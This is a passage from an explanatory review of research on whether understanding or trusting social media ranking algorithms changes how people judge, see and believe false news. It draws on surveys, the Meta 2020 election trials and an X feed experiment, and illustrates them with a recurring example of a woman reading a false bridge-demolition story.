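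Some of what remains could be good sense. X's ranking gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing under a post may help to spread it. If the woman learns that the bridge story is false and knows how replies affect ranking, she may report the post without commenting. She might then rate commenting 1 and the other three actions 4, an average of 3.25, while a neighbour who has never thought about ranking rates all four actions 4. The woman would score as less willing to fight misinformation, although she may have the better plan. The survey did not collect people's reasons for their answers.

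The paper also concludes that more aware people are less likely to seek out opposing views, but the evidence is weaker. The simple correlation was −0.08, which chance could easily produce, and the regression gave a small estimate in the other direction. The conclusion comes from a statistical model in which awareness leads people to think their feeds are narrow, and that belief discourages them from looking for other views. People answered all the questions at one time, so the model cannot establish that order of events.

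The 2021 and 2025 surveys had opposite results on whether people who know more about algorithms are more willing to act, and they differ in too many ways to say why. The 2025 survey came four years later, sampled only young adults, covered social media in general, and had respondents rate their own knowledge instead of taking a quiz. The 2021 data are public and include people aged 18 to 24, so a researcher could test whether age explains the reversal by checking whether quiz scores were associated with willingness to act in that group.

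Neither survey shows whether knowledgeable people judge news more accurately. People who think social media is unreliable may judge news well, or they may doubt true stories along with false ones. Both surveys also used quota samples, which match the population on characteristics such as age and gender but aren't drawn at random. Quotas can't correct for other ways in which people who join survey panels differ from the population, and those people are probably more comfortable online.

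### Feeling sure about the algorithm

The 2025 result led Chung to wonder whether constant use of social media gives people an illusion of understanding it. *Confident kids, cautious elders* (Chung, 2026) compares people's confidence with their knowledge, using a survey of 1,205 American adults aged 18 to over 65. Participants rated their own understanding of how algorithms select, rank and personalise content, and Chung separately measured their awareness of filtering, automated decisions, data use and bias.

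Younger people rated their understanding significantly higher than older people did, but awareness was about the same across age groups. According to Chung, the young tend to be overconfident and the old underconfident. The number of platforms people used each day explained part of the age difference in overconfidence, since people who used more platforms rated their understanding higher relative to their awareness.

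She attributes this to *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in familiar things, which they can mistake for understanding. Someone who has scrolled through TikTok every day for five years has a strong sense of what it will show next, and may mistake that for knowledge of how its ranking works. Chung notes that a survey taken at one point in time cannot prove that heavy use causes overconfidence. Confident people may also join more platforms.

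The flat line is more surprising than the confidence gap, because scores on the 2021 quiz declined modestly with age. Americans aged 18 to 24 averaged 6.36 out of nine, and those aged 65 or older averaged 5.73. Older people may have caught up in the five years since. But the 2026 awareness measure covers nearly the same topics as the 2025 self-rating scale, and if the measure also uses the same kind of question, the study compares two kinds of self-assessment. Young people would then be claiming to understand more in general, but not to be aware of more particular facts. That would still suggest overconfidence, though less strongly than if they claimed to understand ranking and then failed a test on it.

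Chung writes that the mismatch also shows up in how people evaluate the news in their feeds. For example, a young man on the same bus might use six apps a day and be certain he can tell when "the algorithm is pushing something". When he sees the bridge story, he feels that it is bait. He is reacting to the headline's style and to having seen similar posts, but he would not recognise this as guesswork. Because he is sure of his judgement, he sees no reason to look at the council's website.

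A person can be overconfident in the algorithm, in what they have learned through it, or in both. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports on research by Giwon Bahg of Vanderbilt University and two colleagues. They found that when an algorithm tailored information to people's behaviour, people could end up with a biased understanding of the subject and too much confidence in their wrong answers. A course on ranking might warn people about this, but it would not supply the information the feed left out.

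Overconfidence may not always keep people from checking what they believe, however. In *Truth Default or Generalized Skepticism?*, Kang, Thorson and Pak (2025) expected that political information on Facebook would make people overconfident about politics, and that overconfident people would then use traditional media less. They did find a link between this information and overconfidence, but overconfident people used traditional media more. The researchers suggest that such people may go to established outlets to confirm what they think they know. In doing so, they might find out that they are wrong.

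### Surveys in Chile and China

Some of the best samples come from Chile. Correa, Valenzuela and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Relationship Between Algorithmic Literacy and Misinformation*, used a nationally representative face-to-face survey of 1,200 people and a random-dial telephone survey of 2,265 urban adults. They measured what people knew about algorithms and what people did to steer them. In both surveys, people who were more aware of algorithms reported seeing more misinformation. The link between awareness and sharing misinformation was less consistent.

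Correa and colleagues think that awareness helps people recognise misinformation. Aware people may instead be more suspicious of all stories, true or false. Suppose a man sees 80 true stories and 20 false ones in a week, and thinks that 20 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones are misinformation. After reading about algorithms, he suspects 30 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones. He now reports seeing 42 misinformation stories instead of 30, but ten of the 12 additional stories are true.

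The Chilean surveys offer some support for the more hopeful reading, because people with higher algorithmic literacy also tended to know more about the news, which gives them a better chance of spotting a false story. But people who follow the news closely may learn about algorithms from it. In that case, following the news would be improving their judgement, not knowing about algorithms.

Chinese adults seem less cynical than Chung's young Americans. Ren and Jiang (2026), in *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults*, surveyed 951 people aged 18 to 45 and found that frequent users were more aware of algorithms, and that more aware people did more to counteract filtering. Age made no difference. The survey used a convenience sample recruited online. The two results may also differ because resetting one's own feed is a smaller and more rewarding task than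 correcting a stranger, so a person could reasonably do the first and think the second pointless.

### Lessons, explanations and controls

An experiment could settle whether knowing how ranking works makes people better at judging news, which the surveys can't. Researchers would teach a randomly chosen group how ranking works, tell them why each post appeared, or let them adjust the feed, and then ask everyone to judge a mix of true and false headlines. A search of the published research found no experiment that did all of this, though one may exist.

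The study closest to this question is *The Effectiveness of an Educational Intervention on Countering Disinformation* (Gross and Balaban, 2025), which tested a 15-minute lesson on social media's role in spreading disinformation. The 127 participants, aged 18 to 23, took a survey, the experimental group then had the lesson, and everyone took a second survey a week later. The lesson raised participants' ratings of their own social media literacy and reduced their general belief in conspiracy theories.

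Neither result shows better judgement of news. Chung's work gives a reason to be wary of self-rated literacy, since fifteen minutes of teaching might increase confidence more than knowledge. Conspiracy beliefs would also fall if people had grown more doubtful of everything. Gross and Balaban showed participants three Instagram posts, two of them false, but asked only whether they would share them. They had predicted that the lesson would reduce the sharing of fake news, but their summary of the findings mentions no such effect.

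The subtitle of *Enhancing Algorithmic Literacy* describes it as an experimental study of communication students, but its evidence comes from two focus groups, which can't show what effect a lesson has.

The effect of broader media literacy courses depends heavily on what they teach people to do. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* describes a randomised experiment in which American adults received a general lesson, a lesson on health news or neither before rating headlines. The health lesson made people more sceptical of both inaccurate and accurate cancer news. The warning about fake likes that Lee and colleagues tested also caused unwarranted doubt.

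In *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*, people who took a course called MediaWise for Seniors got better at classifying both true and false news, while a comparison group did not. They were also more likely to say that they had researched stories before judging them, which could explain the difference. Facts about ranking are more like a general warning, because software that predicts replies does so for every post, true or false. To improve people's judgment, a lesson on ranking would probably need to end with them looking something up.

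Explanations attached to individual posts have the same problem. FeedVis, the tool that revealed hidden Facebook posts, helped people form theories about the ranking, but its designers did not test whether it changed how people judged news. Suppose the grey label above the bridge story read "You are seeing this because you often comment on posts about the council". The woman could no longer mistake the label for an endorsement, as she could with "Recommended for you". But an accurate story about the council would carry the same label, so it would not help her judge whether the bridge story was true.

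A more useful explanation would include information relevant to the evidence. If a label showed that all five posts about the demolition linked to the same article, she would know to raise her belief to 69% rather than 92%. Software can detect a shared link without judging whether the article is right.

Explanations of ranking may also have less to correct than their supporters assume. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people identical posts in different orders in an imitation of Reddit's popular feed, and a post's rank did not change how trustworthy people found it. Lower-ranked posts did get about 40% less engagement, though participants rarely gave rank as a reason for their choices. People are unlikely to guard against an influence they don't notice, even if they could describe it in a quiz.

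Controls change the feed without changing how the reader reasons. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large field experiment on Facebook in which a simple interface prompted people to choose which news to follow. The interface produced a lasting reduction in the partisan slant of the news they followed. When it also included information, that news became substantially more reliable. Without the interface, then, many people had been following news that did not match their own stated preferences, and the interface narrowed the difference.

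This does not show that anyone became better at judging a headline. If the woman used such an interface to replace some obscure outlets with careful ones, more of the stories in her feed would be true, and she would make fewer mistakes without reasoning any differently. Recognising good outlets would help her more than knowing how much weight the ranking gives a reply.

The interface prompted people to choose, whereas users have to find most platform settings themselves. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. An optional switch to a chronological feed would therefore appeal least to the people who spend the most time in ranked ones. A change to the ranking reaches everyone, including people who know nothing about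 it. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to the ranking affected what participants came to believe.

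## Do these judgements change how much false news people see and believe?

The woman's view of her feed matters beyond one headline only if it changes how many false stories she sees or believes. If she trusts the feed, she may click on and share more of what it shows her. The software learns from those actions and may show her more false stories, which may leave her with more false beliefs. Trust could also make each false story more persuasive.

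In the earlier example, someone saw 20 false stories a month and believed six. If trusting the feed brought her two more false stories a month and raised the share she believes from 30% to 33%, she would believe about 7.3. Each change is an increase of a tenth, and together they raise the number she believes by about a fifth. But the route through clicks works only if trust affects what people click, those clicks affect what the feed shows, and what the feed shows affects what people believe.

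### From trust to clicks, and from clicks to the feed

Most evidence that these judgements affect behaviour comes from mock feeds. People in the experiment by Epstein and colleagues shared more of the posts that had high engagement counts, and those in the news-finds-me experiment tended to act on algorithm-picked stories before reading them. In ordinary browsing, even good information about which publishers to trust seems to change habits only a little. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022) reports a test in which articles appeared with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news publishers. On average, the ratings did little to improve the quality of the news people read and did not reduce misperceptions. A publisher's rating is much better evidence of whether a story is true than the story's position in a feed, so readers' ideas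 about ranking are unlikely to change their clicks much more than the ratings did.

Distrust doesn't reliably reduce engagement either. If the woman doubts the bridge story and replies "Where's your source?", X's formula gives her reply the same weight as a believer's. The model may then predict that she will reply to similar posts and show her more of them. A sceptic who replies could see more false news than a trusting reader who scrolls past. None of the studies of trust measured how often this happens.

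The second step has better evidence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The researchers could see which accounts were followed by 556 of the people who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Among those moved to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

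Following an account affects what people see for longer than clicking on a post does. A participant who follows an activist whom the algorithm introduced will still see the activist's posts after she returns to the chronological feed. But following a conservative account does not necessarily mean seeing false news, and the researchers did not examine whether people who trusted the feed were quicker to follow the accounts it suggested.

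### What happens when researchers change the feed

In the laboratory, exposure to false claims raises belief in them. Alabri (2026), in *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised controlled trials that found an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the misinformation would hold the false belief more strongly than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 58% of the time. The title of an earlier paper, *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*, suggests that exposure may change little besides belief.

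Outside the lab, a false claim is one post among hundreds, and someone who misses it in their feed may hear it from a friend or relative. To find out how exposure affects people in those conditions, researchers have to change real feeds.

Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several such experiments with users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of a randomly chosen group with chronological ones. Iyer (2023) summarises this trial and two others from the project in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

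| Change to the Facebook feed | Content from untrustworthy sources | What people thought afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Its share rose by more than two-thirds | No detectable change in polarisation or in knowledge of the election and the news |
| No reshared posts | Fell | No detectable change in how accurate people thought various factual claims were |
| About a third less from politically like-minded sources | Fell | No measurable change in eight political attitudes |

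In the first row, users without the algorithmic feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which counts against the view that ranking is what fills feeds with false news. They also saw about half as much uncivil content and spent much less time on the platform. Facebook's emergency measures at the time may explain part of the difference.

The last two trials changed people's exposure to false news only as a side effect. In the reshare trial, the researchers asked about the accuracy of particular claims, so its result bears most directly on belief. However, removing reshares seems to have reduced people's knowledge of recent news. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) covers the third trial, which had 23,377 participants and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Its main outcomes were attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, which a person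 can hold without believing anything false.

#### Removing the repeat offenders

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, targeted untrustworthy sources directly in a trial that ran on the same dates. They defined these as pages, groups, accounts and websites with at least two strikes from Meta for posts that outside fact-checkers had rated as misinformation. The researchers removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 participants.

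Exposure in the feed fell by about 70%. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that, with the posts removed, Facebook users saw content from these sources an average of 2.6 times a day instead of 5.6, and Instagram users 10.6 times instead of 22.9. Both figures fell by about 54%, less than the drop in the feed, probably because people also came across these sources elsewhere, for example by visiting a page.

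The researchers had preregistered ten outcomes for each platform, including polarisation, trust in the media, belief in false claims and how well people told true statements from false ones. None changed measurably, even among people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand. With thousands of people in each group, the trial could have detected average differences in these outcomes of well under a tenth of a standard deviation.

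Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), thinks the result is sound but easy to overstate. He raises several objections in his UTS commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

First, the trial removed very little. It took away about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day on Facebook, and about 12 of 1,050 on Instagram. A Facebook user therefore missed about 270 posts over the 91 days, and some of those may have been true, since untrustworthy sources also publish true stories. If one in ten was false, for example, the user missed 27 false stories in three months. A survey can ask about only a handful of claims, so a missing story could affect the answers only if it made one of those claims and the person hadn't heard it elsewhere.

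This objection only slightly weakens the main finding. Three posts a day is a small dose because the average participant was seeing only about six. If that is all the false news in an ordinary feed, removing most of it can't have much effect on an ordinary user.

The stronger objection is that fact-checkers may not have flagged all the false news. Meta's partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software then matched their verdicts to other posts and labelled about 180 million pieces of content over the year, but the researchers counted any source this process missed as trustworthy. For posts about COVID vaccines, Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading material had 46 times the total impact of everything the fact-checkers caught. In the bridge story, for example, no national fact-checker would investigate a claim about Mill Bridge, so the outlet could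 invent a demolition every week without getting a strike.

Rizoiu also points out that the comparison group was not using ordinary Facebook. From about early November 2020, Meta ran 63 emergency measures to slow false content for everyone. These measures cut the untrustworthy share of feeds by around 24%, according to an estimate in one reanalysis of a companion trial. The participants were volunteers, and 12 of the 30 researchers were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

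Meta has since ended its fact-checking programme in the United States (in April 2025), so the strikes that defined an untrustworthy source no longer exist there. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure could increase considerably as a result.

#### Leaving the platform

A much larger intervention does seem to change belief a little. In a trial from the same project, randomly chosen users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election, drawn from 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) report in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* that people who left Facebook were less likely to recognise current events but better at separating true claims from false ones, and they believed three false claims modestly less.

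Those users gave up everything on Facebook, including their friends' posts and accurate news, so the result can't be attributed to false stories alone. The result also isn't consistent across studies. In a 2018 experiment that Li and colleagues cite, people who stopped using Facebook for a month ended up with less accurate political knowledge.

#### Turning the algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues got a different result on X because of how they designed their experiment. Before it began, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so random assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

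Switching it off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as on Facebook. Switching it on did. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
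- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

The researchers think the accounts that people follow explain the asymmetry. The algorithm promoted conservative content and pushed down posts by traditional media, and it led some users to follow conservative activists. Users who later switched it off still followed those accounts. If the same thing happens on Facebook, a trial that only takes the algorithm away from people who have used it for years would miss any effects it had already had on them.

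The result is limited as evidence about false news because the researchers measured opinions and did not test anyone on true and false stories. A person can decide that inflation matters more after reading only accurate articles. The result also rests on the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, an unusual minority on a platform where the algorithmic feed is the default. The combined shift in policy views was 0.12 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the switched group would give a more conservative answer than one from the other group about 53% of the time. X has also rebuilt its ranking since 2023, so the effect may now differ in size or direction.

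### Who sees most of the false news

False news goes mostly to a small group of users, so averages can hide what happens to them. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues measured exposure across all active adult accounts in the United States, about 231 million on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. About 23% of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content. On average, they each saw about 13 times as much of it as other users.

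For the most exposed 2.5% of users, at least 14% of everything they saw on Facebook came from untrustworthy sources, as did roughly 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, found the same pattern across earlier research. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Budak and colleagues argue that most of these people look for such content, and that on average algorithms steer users towards more moderate material. They think public debate blames algorithms too much and users' own demand too little. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on the 2026 trial, takes a similar view in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*. She says most people are not very interested in politics, and those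 who do see untrustworthy content already have firm opinions and may seek it out.

In the 2026 trial, most exposure to untrustworthy sources came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshares. The woman's decision about whether to follow the outlet behind the bridge story could therefore matter more than anything she infers from the story's position in her feed, since following the outlet would bring her its posts for years.

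However, what people choose to see is partly shaped by what algorithms show them. On X, some users followed activists after the algorithm showed them the activists' posts. A later count would record posts from those activists as coming from accounts the users had chosen. Facebook also suggests pages and groups to follow, so some of the choices in the 2020 data may have begun as recommendations.

A null result is also harder to interpret when exposure is concentrated among a few people. Suppose removing untrustworthy sources lowered false belief by 0.28 standard deviations, the average laboratory effect, but only among the most exposed 2.5%. The average change across all participants would be 0.007, about a sixth of the smallest effect that a trial with 8,000 people in each group can reliably detect. If the most exposed people made up 2.5% of the participants, each group would have had about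 200 of them, just enough to detect an effect of 0.28. The researchers detected no effect among people with high exposure, but their estimates for those people are less precise.

Budak and colleagues report that Americans estimate 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. If that were true of someone's feed, doubting every story would be sensible, since in the earlier example blanket doubt became worthwhile once more than 60% of stories were false. They also report that, in measurements from the 2016 election, untrustworthy sites supplied 6.7% of the political links people saw on Twitter. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because fact-checkers miss some false stories and many people count true but one-sided stories as misinformation. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people doubt far more than their feeds warrant.

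These measurements come mainly from the United States and western Europe. Budak and colleagues say the harms may be worse in countries where platforms invest less in moderation and find it harder to detect false content in the local languages.

### Do people who trust social media believe more falsehoods?

Trust in the feed might also affect how much false news people believe without changing how much they see. If two people saw the same ten false stories, the one who trusted the feed might believe more of them.

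Xizhu Xiao, Porismita Borah and Yan Su conducted the survey that people usually cite on this question, recruiting 760 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk in the first phase of the pandemic. *Trust in social media linked to heightened susceptibility to COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Dolan, 2021) reports that people who got most of their news from social media were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, both about COVID-19 and about older subjects such as the moon landing. The link was stronger among those who said they trusted the news they found there. People who tended to identify misinformation held fewer conspiracy beliefs, but only if their trust in social media was lower.

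That last result fits the idea that people who trust a feed make less use of their other defences against false news. The woman might be able to spot a dubious headline but not bother, because she assumes the feed has already filtered out false stories. But the researchers surveyed people only once, and people who already believed that COVID-19 was a biological weapon may have come to trust social media because it was the only place where they found others who agreed with them.

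#### A model with arrows

Some researchers try to separate such explanations with a *path model*, a diagram in which arrows connect survey measures. Software estimates the strength of each arrow while holding other variables constant. An arrow with a strength of 0.1 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the first measure score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the second.

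Liu (2026), in *Political identity, algorithmic news exposure, and trust in digital media*, surveyed 420 Australian adults who read news online. Participants reported how often they came across news through recommendations and personalised feeds, and answered questions about *motivated reasoning*, the habit of judging political news in ways that protect what one already believes. To measure susceptibility to misinformation, Liu asked participants about it and had them rate four accurate and four misleading headlines.

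| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic exposure to motivated reasoning | 0.115 |
| Motivated reasoning to susceptibility | 0.335 |
| Algorithmic exposure to susceptibility | 0.133 |
| Susceptibility to trust in digital media | −0.283 |
| Motivated reasoning to trust in digital media | −0.293 |
| Algorithmic exposure to trust in digital media | 0.077 |

The last path has a p-value of 0.074, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If there were no direct link, chance alone would produce a path at least that far from zero about 7% of the time.

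In this sample, people who saw more news through algorithms trusted digital media about as much as anyone else. The direct path from exposure to trust is 0.077, but three indirect routes add up to −0.083 and nearly cancel it. The size of each indirect route is the product of the paths along it. The longest, through motivated reasoning and then susceptibility, is 0.115 × 0.335 × −0.283, or about −0.011. The other two are −0.038 and −0.034.

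Liu's result also points the opposite way from the 2021 survey. Among the Australians, people who were more susceptible to misinformation trusted digital media less. Part of the susceptibility score came from statements such as "I sometimes find it difficult to judge whether political news online is true", and people who agree with that have a reason to be wary. But the pattern held when Liu analysed the headline test separately. The two surveys may differ because they measured trust in different things, though neither can test this explanation. For example, people who believe stories that newspapers deny could trust what they find on social media but distrust digital news in general, which includes the newspapers' own apps.

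#### Why the arrows could point the other way

A one-time survey can't show which variable causes which. Suppose algorithmic exposure has a correlation of 0.3 with motivated reasoning, and motivated reasoning has a correlation of 0.5 with susceptibility to false news. If exposure increases motivated reasoning, which in turn increases susceptibility, then exposure and susceptibility will have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The correlation will also be 0.15 if susceptible people become more partisan in their reasoning and then spend more time in ranked feeds, or if motivated reasoning causes both of the others. All three explanations predict the same survey data, so no software can tell from that data which one is right.

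Cause and effect could quite plausibly run the other way here, because ranking responds to what users do. A woman who already thinks the council is corrupt will linger on stories about it, and the feed will show her more. Adjusting for age, education or interest in politics, as Liu did, removes those explanations but doesn't show which of the remaining variables came first. Liu acknowledges this and describes the paths as associations.

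Experiments in which researchers assign the trust or the doubt avoid this problem. The warning about fake likes that Lee and colleagues tested made people doubt a post they saw soon afterwards, but the researchers did not test whether those people believed fewer false stories a month later.

#### Following the same people over time

Tracking people for months is the next best method, because researchers can compare each person with herself over time. Li and colleagues ran two panels with the polling company YouGov. One ran around the 2020 election, with five surveys over about two months, and the other was on COVID-19, with seven monthly surveys from December 2020. Volunteers let YouGov record their browsing and app use, which gave usable data for 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second.

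Before each survey, Li and colleagues turned news stories that had recently drawn heavy engagement on social media into short true and false statements, which participants then rated. The researchers converted the ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for how well participants told true statements from false ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The average was about 0.75 in both panels.

People who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram were not statistically significantly worse at this, whether the researchers counted minutes, visits or hours of the day with at least one visit. When participants reported their own use, heavier YouTube use was associated with slightly better scores in both panels, and heavier Twitter use in one. These associations disappeared in the tracking data, so they probably came from participants misremembering their use.

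Li and colleagues also came close to testing whether trust makes exposure more harmful. They expected heavy use to matter most for people who named a platform as their most important source of news, but found no sign that it did. However, people can rely on a source without trusting it. Many told the Reuters Institute that they used social networks for news while considering them unreliable.

A more basic limit of the panels is that time on a platform shows little about what a person saw there. An hour of cooking videos counts the same as an hour of election rumours. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of use can't distinguish algorithmic curation, among other things, and that the small number of people who see most false news may be different. They also had to rely on volunteers willing to have their devices tracked.

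Like many earlier studies, theirs found little or no effect. Garrett (2019), in *Social media’s contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections*, found that using social media for political information slightly increased false beliefs about President Obama in 2012, mainly among strong partisans, but had no such effect on beliefs about his opponent. Garrett found no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues in 2016.

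### Did any trial measure what people thought the ranking meant?

Judging by their published outcomes, none of these trials measured what readers infer from a post's place in the feed. Gauthier and colleagues asked about party loyalty, policy, Trump, Ukraine and satisfaction with life. Guess and colleagues measured polarisation, knowledge and participation. The closest outcome is trust in the media, which the 2026 trial measured, but a person can distrust the media and still think the algorithm picks out true news.

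This leaves two possible explanations for the results on X. Participants had to use one tab, either "For you" or "Following", for seven weeks, so they knew which feed they were seeing. Some may have changed their minds because of the posts they saw, and others because they took posts chosen for them more seriously. The researchers' evidence on accounts and content favours the first explanation, but they did not measure anything that would have detected the second.

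The trial that removed untrustworthy sources better isolates the effect of exposure. Hardly anyone would notice three missing posts among 250, so participants presumably went on thinking about their feeds as before. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether a different understanding of the feed would have changed what people believed.

An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of what ranking shows people from the effect of what they think about it. Researchers would give half the participants a ranked feed and half a chronological one, then teach half of each group that ranking predicts reactions and doesn't check facts. After some months, everyone would judge the same true and false stories. If the lesson helped only people with ranked feeds, their beliefs about ranking must have been misleading them. If the lesson made no difference in either group, what people think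 about ranking probably matters less than what it shows them.

### What gets posted

All these trials compare people who see different selections from the same pool of posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes the pool for everyone over time, because it rewards some messages and people who post learn which ones spread. He calls ranking a "selection environment" and thinks serious harm can coexist with weak effects in persuasion trials because of these changes to the pool.

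An individual-level trial would miss such an effect because the effect reaches both groups equally. Suppose that several years of ranking have led local outlets to write alarming headlines, and that the share of misleading local stories has risen from 5% to 10%. Researchers then move half the participants to a chronological feed. Because the outlets have already changed their habits, both halves see about 10%, and the researchers find no difference although ranking has doubled the share. Iyer lists a milder form of this problem as one possible reason for the null results on Facebook, since people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

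Readers' judgements matter again here, but this has little to do with whether they believe the story. The outlet learns from the 640 replies under the bridge headline that it worked, whether the people who wrote them were frightened, furious or correcting it. If Clementson is right, the woman's reply could have a bigger effect on other people, by increasing the false news they see, than her belief in the headline has on her.

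The argument comes from a commentary, and its logic doesn't establish that the effect is large. To measure the effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities, or for the people who post, and track what they write over the following months. That is much harder than switching one user's feed and would need a platform's help.

The limited evidence is mixed. When Facebook reduced the visibility of news, news organisations kept posting at about the same rate, although they may have changed what they wrote, which Talaga and colleagues did not examine. On X, the code that Mick described in December 2026 includes a label for posts that fish for replies, which suggests that some people have learned to write them.
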